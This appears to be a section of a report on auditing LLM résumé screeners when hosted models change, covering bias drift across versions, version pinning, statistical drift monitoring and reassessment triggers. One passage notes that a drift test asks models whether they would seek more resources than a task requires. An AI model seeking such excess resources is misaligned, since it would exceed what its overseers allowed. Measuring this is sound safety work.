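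The objection is right about ability, but it matters less for an impact assessment because applicants are affected by the decisions the screener actually makes, whatever it is capable of. If the model starts formatting its answers differently and the firm's software misreads them, applicants can lose interviews. Knowing whether the model's behavior or its ability has changed helps the firm choose a remedy, because a better prompt or more tolerant software may correct a change in behavior but will not restore a lost ability.

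Chen, Zaharia and Zou checked how often the same version contradicted itself and found rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent, according to Kaplan. These rates give some idea of how much apparent change is noise. Kaplan points out that none of the behavioural drift studies in a review of the field stated how small a change it could have detected. Some studies have found little change. In one that Facchini cites, GPT-3.5's responses to tests of 18 biases in managerial decisions were largely consistent between an early and a late version.

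### How much notice customers get

In October 2026, Facchini read the documentation, policies and terms of the five providers and Together AI. The table compares the minimum notice each company says it gives before retiring a generally available model with what happened to the audited models.

| Company | Stated minimum notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1, which closes in January 2027 |
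| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date found for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice, the provider gave half of what it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice. The promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. One person coded the documents once, with help from a language model. Large customers may also have negotiated better terms.

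Even with six months' notice of a model's retirement, a customer cannot know how long an audit will stay accurate. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An audit from 14 September therefore described the model served under that name for only 24 days. After the redirect, Facchini tested Gemini 3.8 Flash under its own name and measured an elite effect of 0.61, compared with 0.41 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

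### Whether an old audit still shows the direction

Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring suggests that an old audit may still be partly useful, depending on whether the bias it found belongs to one model or to models in general, and on who controls changes to the model. If models in general share the bias and a provider controls the model, the bias will remain after the model changes, but the audit's measurement of it will no longer be valid. The old audit would then indicate the direction of the bias but not its size.

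The preference for elite universities fits this account well. It appeared in all 16 runs across five providers. When six models judged six pitches in October 2026, the preference was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Founders with women's names also received more on average in all 16 runs, though the effect ranged from 0.07 to 0.54.

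But Facchini chose a bias that was large and present in every model, because a small one would have been hard to track. Its persistence is therefore weak evidence about biases in general. The preference for French names was also clearly visible in the first audit of GPT-4.1, at 0.30, but it had disappeared a year later.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of job candidates who were identical except for their names, one typically Black and the other typically White. Each model judged 24,024 pairs at temperature zero, using about 6,000 real US job postings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, recommended candidates with White names for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names (interval 1.82 to 2.43).

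Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after correction for testing 14 models. On gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women.

The evidence for a reversal relies on a single 2023 model as its starting point, and other models of that time may not have favoured White or male candidates. Size may matter as well as age, since Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black candidates by 3.01 points while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, released a few months later, showed almost no difference. But within OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White candidates in the 2023 model to 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in GPT-4o mini, and then to no clear difference in GPT-5.4 mini. A customer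 who relied on an audit of the 2023 model would have been wrong about which group GPT-4o mini favoured.

Even a change as small as these gaps can move a result across a threshold. The racial gap shifted by 2.7 percentage points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. If a new model moved the invented firm's selection rate for group B by that much and left group A's at 30 per cent, the ratio would rise from 0.83 to 0.92 or fall to 0.74.

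Gao and colleagues suggest that training after 2023 pushed models away from the patterns in their source text, though they did not test this. If they are right, developers are most likely to change the biases that matter most in discrimination law, because those attract the most scrutiny. Developers have less reason to remove a preference for Harvard, which may be why it lasted. The claim that a bias keeps its direction when the model changes would then be most reliable for biases that few regulators ask about.

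An assessor also can't tell from one audit whether a bias is widely shared among models. Testing several models from different providers would help, and Facchini recommends auditing successive models instead of a single one. Even if today's models agree, the next generation may differ from them.

An old finding of bias is still a good reason to look for the same bias in the current model, and it can suggest where to look first, but finding no bias in an older model is a poor reason to skip the test. Gao and colleagues found no clear racial gap in Claude 3 Haiku but a significant gap of 0.70 points in favour of Black candidates in the later Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference between the two results could be chance, but the earlier result gave no indication of the later gap.

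## Pinning the version, detecting changes and deciding when to reassess

The invented firm can prevent some changes by pinning, which means requesting a fixed snapshot or running fixed weights itself. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training.) The firm also needs to detect the changes that pinning does not prevent and decide in advance how to respond.

### What each kind of pinning fixes

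Pointers, or floating names, offer the least protection. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new models behind the name chat-latest on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and each entry recommends other models for business use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counted ten documented releases behind DeepSeek's deepseek-chat in 19 months. Names can also be ambiguous. In a list from May 2026, Google gives the same string for Gemini 2.5 Pro's stable version and its automatically updated name.

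A snapshot should keep the weights fixed, and OpenAI strongly recommends using one for any application in regular use, "to ensure consistent behavior". But the only identifier on OpenAI's reference page for one model, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no date. Anthropic has also dropped dates from its model IDs, but it states in *Model IDs and versioning* that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". Its short names for models before the 4.6 generation are still pointers to model IDs. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

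Decisions can still change under Anthropic's promise. On the same page, Anthropic warns that request routing, safety filters and the software that picks words can all change, and that such updates occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". The effects of such changes are not always minor. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on a 2025 incident in which routing errors affected up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI corrected a fault in how they processed images. The models' names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A firm that submits scanned résumés as images would have had to repeat its evaluation.

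The firm has the most control if it runs an open model on its own machines. It can keep the weights, serving software and standing instructions unchanged for as long as it likes, though its staff can still change the model's decisions by upgrading a driver or replacing a processor.

| What the firm uses | What stays fixed | What may still change |
|---|---|---|
| Floating name | Only the prompt and settings the firm sends | The model and everything around it |
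| Provider's snapshot | The weights | Serving software, hardware, filters, routing, hidden instructions and default settings |
| Open weights on its own machines | Everything the firm leaves alone | Whatever its staff upgrade or replace |

With a snapshot, the firm can at least specify every setting the provider accepts, including how much the model should reason, so that its requests don't depend on defaults.

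The firm should also fix which company runs the model. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Of the seven hosts they studied, only Together AI publishes the number format in which it runs each open model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) monitored one version of the Kimi K2 model at several hosts in November 2025. Nearly every check at DeepInfra found a change, while checks of the service run by Moonshot, the model's developer, found none.

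The model host Replicate identifies each version by a content hash, a code calculated from the version's files that changes if the files change. An assessor who records the hash can request exactly the same version later. The assessor still has to trust Replicate to run that version, but the example shows that most hosts could identify versions much better than they do.

### What outsiders can verify

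A firm that wants to rely on a provider's published safety tests needs to know whether they apply to the model it receives. Abraham and Bucknall checked whether an outsider could connect the tests to that model at nine providers. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the tested version by an identifier that customers can request, and some of its results were the highest from several internal versions. No provider let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report.

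OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main but does not specify which snapshot produced them. Customers request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, so they cannot tell from the report whether the results apply to the version they use.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, assessed 13 companies, seven that develop models and six that host them. To pass, a company had to identify the version it evaluated, show customers which version was answering, and explain which changes would lead to a new evaluation. None did all three. The researchers also found that answers varied between services, between languages and over 30 days, but could not trace the variation to a cause.

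These criteria are strict enough that a company can fail them while serving exactly the model it tested. One person scored the providers for *Silent Updates*, although the co-author then checked the evidence behind the scores. The practical consequence for the invented firm is only that a provider's safety report cannot replace a test of the firm's own configuration.

The firm should check that the provider's terms allow that test. Six of the nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking, or restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. Cohere's terms exclude "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", which could cover a firm testing its own screener even though it is not building a rival model. Written permission that also covers an outside auditor would remove the doubt.

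### Comparing new answers with old ones

To detect changes, the firm regularly reruns a fixed set of cases. Suppose it sets aside 200 résumés, 100 from each group, and runs each one five times under the deployed configuration. It stores all 1,000 decisions and repeats the runs on several other days while it has no reason to suspect a change. Comparing these early batches shows how much results vary when nothing has changed. Later batches are evidence of a change only if they differ from the early ones by more than the early ones differ from each other.

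The comparison needs a measure of distance. Leshin and colleagues use the energy distance, which is twice the average difference between an old answer and a new one, minus the average difference between two old answers and the average difference between two new ones. For a yes-or-no decision with probability *p* before and *q* now, this is

2[*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] − 2*p*(1 − *p*) − 2*q*(1 − *q*) = 2(*p* − *q*)².

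This is twice what a reworded prompt adds to the flip rate, so it shrinks small changes in the same way. But increases in some applicants' chances cannot cancel out decreases in others'.

The firm adds up the distances for all 200 résumés. To see whether the total could be due to chance, it shuffles the "old" and "new" labels among each résumé's ten decisions and checks how often a shuffled total is at least as large as the real one. A service that behaves differently at busy times can also produce a large total, so the early batches should cover several days and times of day.

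Frequent checking creates false alarms. A firm that ran an independent test every week at the usual 5 per cent level would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Stability Monitor, built by Leshin and colleagues, deals with this by accumulating evidence across checks. The method is like a series of bets, in which a gambler starts with one euro and bets at fair odds that the model has changed. If it has not, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 euros, however long the betting continues. But Stability Monitor compares every new batch with the same baseline, so an unusual baseline could distort a whole series of checks.

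Each check takes 800 requests with answers of a few tokens. In trials on a machine the researchers controlled, the system detected a switch to a different model, a newer version, different serving software or a less precise number format at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which would be about 18 hours with hourly checks but 18 weeks with weekly ones.

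An alarm does not show whether any applicant was affected. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at a host called Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The switch may or may not have altered anyone's decisions. General test questions are good for detecting a change, but the firm needs to test with its own résumés to find out whether its shortlist changed.

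Borderline résumés are the most sensitive to change. Leshin and colleagues describe a rival method, B3IT, that looks for prompts on which a model is nearly undecided between possible next words. Such prompts may stop being borderline after a change, so the assessor may have to find new ones. As with the floor, borderline cases exaggerate the effect on ordinary applicants, so the firm could use them to detect a change and a random sample to measure its size.

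### How small a change the check can detect

Kaplan built a test for two small open models and measured how small a change it could detect. The test has 30 questions, each in six wordings, on topics such as whether the model would seek more resources than its task requires. Each of 40 versions of the models answered the full set twice, so the two sets of answers should differ only randomly. The 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero for two versions, the number expected by chance.

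For a model that gave the safe answer 95 per cent of the time, the smallest change the test would detect 80 per cent of the time was about 3 percentage points. For less consistent models, it was between about 6.5 and 11 points. With 35 harmful requests, each in only one wording, it was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the models being tested, and the model that scored the replies contributed only 2 to 16 per cent. Adding questions would therefore help much more than improving the scorer, although halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions.

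Kaplan also found that an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same even though two of them clearly changed. The invented firm should therefore separately track each group's selection rate, the floor and the response to missing qualifications.

With a floor of 10 per cent, a check on the firm's 200 résumés can reliably detect a change of about 2.8 points in the overall selection rate on those cases, or about 5.6 points in the gap between the two groups. If a new model lowered group B's rate by 5 points and left group A's unchanged, as in the earlier example where the ratio fell from 0.83 to 0.67, the check would miss the change in the gap about 30 per cent of the time. A regular check of this size is a reasonable way to detect large changes, but it cannot replace a new assessment of group differences.

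Fixed cases also cannot show that the applicants have changed. If the firm starts to recruit for a different kind of job, tests on its 200 stored résumés will keep producing the same reassuring results.

### What to record with each decision

When a check does find a change, the firm has to work out which applicants it affected. For that it needs a record of every decision, made at the time, containing:

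- the model identifier it requested, the one the provider returned, and the company that ran the model;
- the date and time, and any server fingerprint;
- the exact prompt version and every setting, including the amount of reasoning;
- the résumé text as the model received it, after extraction from the file;
- the full reply, the decision that the software took from it, and any refusals or retries;
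- the recruiter's final decision, where there was one.

OpenAI describes the server fingerprint as a way to "monitor changes in the backend", but a matching fingerprint and identical settings do not guarantee identical output. A new fingerprint is a reason to repeat the fixed cases, unless the host routinely rotates through dozens of fingerprints.

The firm should manage prompts as carefully as models. OpenAI advises customers to keep prompts in their application's code, where staff can review and test each edit, and it scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026. The firm should store applicants' group membership apart from these records, where recruiters cannot see it but an assessor can use it to calculate selection rates for each version.

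*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* (2026) proposes a similar package for research papers: a small set of test cases, machine-readable details of the model and settings, and a script that reruns the test. An impact assessment could include the same three items, with invented résumés in place of real ones, so that readers could check whether the system still behaves as described.

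### Which events call for a new assessment

Abraham and Bucknall propose that three kinds of change should trigger action by providers. A large change in ability or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in answers would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or a standing instruction would require disclosure. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

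If a firm makes decisions about people, updating the documentation is not enough when the model drifts. If a screening model starts rejecting applicants it used to shortlist, the old assessment no longer describes what happens to them. The firm could use a schedule like this one.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Regular check finds only ordinary variation | Record the result and the smallest change the check could have detected |
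| Provider announces a fix or a new filter, or a regular check raises an alarm | Repeat the fixed cases immediately |
| Repeat confirms that decisions have changed | Partial reassessment |
| Staff edit the prompt without changing the criteria | Partial reassessment before use |
| New model, criteria, answer format or cutoff | Full reassessment before use |
| New kind of job or applicant | Full reassessment for those cases |
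| Reviewer finds a serious error | Test similar cases, whatever the averages show |

A partial reassessment uses the fixed cases and a fresh sample of recent applicants to measure the floor, the selection rates and the response to missing qualifications. The firm moves to a full reassessment if any result passes a limit it set beforehand. Starting with a partial reassessment matters for small edits, because staff would soon stop correcting typing errors in the prompt, or stop reporting the corrections, if each one meant weeks of testing.

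### Running the old and new versions together

When a provider announces a replacement, the firm should run both versions on the same recent résumés, in mixed order and over the same days. It can then let the new version process live applications for a few weeks while recruiters see only the old version's decisions. This would reveal problems that don't appear in stored cases, such as a new file format from which the software extracts text badly.

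Suppose the firm runs last season's 2,000 résumés once through each version, and the two disagree on 15 per cent of them. The measured change in the gap between the groups' selection rates then has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Even if the measured change is zero, group B's selection rate could have fallen from 25 to 21.6 per cent while group A's stayed at 30, which would lower the ratio of the two rates from 0.83 to 0.72. If 10 of those 15 points arise because each version gives varying decisions on the same résumé, running every résumé five times through each version reduces the margin to 2.3 points. That takes 20,000 requests, but each one is short.

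Chishti and colleagues recommend setting a separate limit for each kind of risk and adopting a new version only if it meets every limit, so that an improvement in one area cannot hide a failure in another. They tried this on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable, but several models broke the rules for structured output. A screener could fail in the same way if its software expects one exact word.

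Their trial also shows how a small test can mislead. One model's database function passed every check one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of a silent update, but with three to five runs per prompt, chance could easily produce the same result. They chose their limits by intuition and acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to calibrate them. The invented firm can do somewhat better by accepting a new version only when the whole interval for each measure lies inside its limit, as in an equivalence test.

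### What notice to ask for, and what pinning costs

Published notice periods mostly concern retirement. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get only two weeks. The company kept to the six months for the first GPT-5 snapshot, announcing in June 2026 that it would shut the model down on 11 December. Google stops accepting new users of a model on its cloud service a month before retirement, so an auditor appointed during that month may be unable to test it.

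The firm should also ask for a contract that requires notice of changes to filters, routing, hidden instructions and number formats. It needs the old and new versions to both stay available for at least as long as a full reassessment takes, including the time recruiters need to read résumés. For urgent safety fixes, it can reasonably expect only a prompt explanation afterwards. A small customer may get none of these terms, and then has to rely on frequent checks and on recruiters who can take over if the screener fails one. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, which would at least give them more time.

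Pinning a version preserves its faults and any bias it has. A firm that had managed to freeze GPT-6 Sol on the day of its release would have kept the fault in image processing, which would have disadvantaged anyone who sent a scanned résumé. A delay in fixing problems matters more for a chatbot that advises patients than for a résumé screener, because a safety problem in the chatbot could injure someone.

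Retirement also forces a large change at once. The first GPT-5 snapshot will have lasted 16 months, and OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as its replacement, so a firm that pinned it throughout has to skip several releases. For decisions about people, pinning is still better than using a floating name, because otherwise nobody can tell which model an assessment describes. The firm should move to newer snapshots on its own schedule, well before the old one is retired. It should accept urgent fixes immediately, rerun its fixed set of test cases the same day, and have recruiters review rejections until it has the results.

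### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators have faced a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale, and a significant change can require another review, which discourages makers from improving software that learns from data. In December 2022, Congress allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan for AI software should describe the planned changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new submission.

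One important advantage of following the precedent is that the firm has to set the tests and limits before seeing the new version's results, when it has no reason yet to excuse disappointing results. The EU AI Act similarly exempts changes that a provider planned for in its initial conformity assessment. The firm's plan might cover a newer snapshot from the same provider, with the same prompt and answer format, and name the person who can reject it. A move from yes-or-no decisions to rankings would fall outside the plan and require a full reassessment.

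But a device maker usually decides what to change and when, and the FDA expects the plan to describe specific modifications. The firm cannot describe a general-purpose model that its provider has not yet built, so it can approve in advance only the conditions for adopting one. If the provider changes a filter overnight, applicants receive the new decisions before the firm can apply those conditions, and it has to rely on its regular checks.
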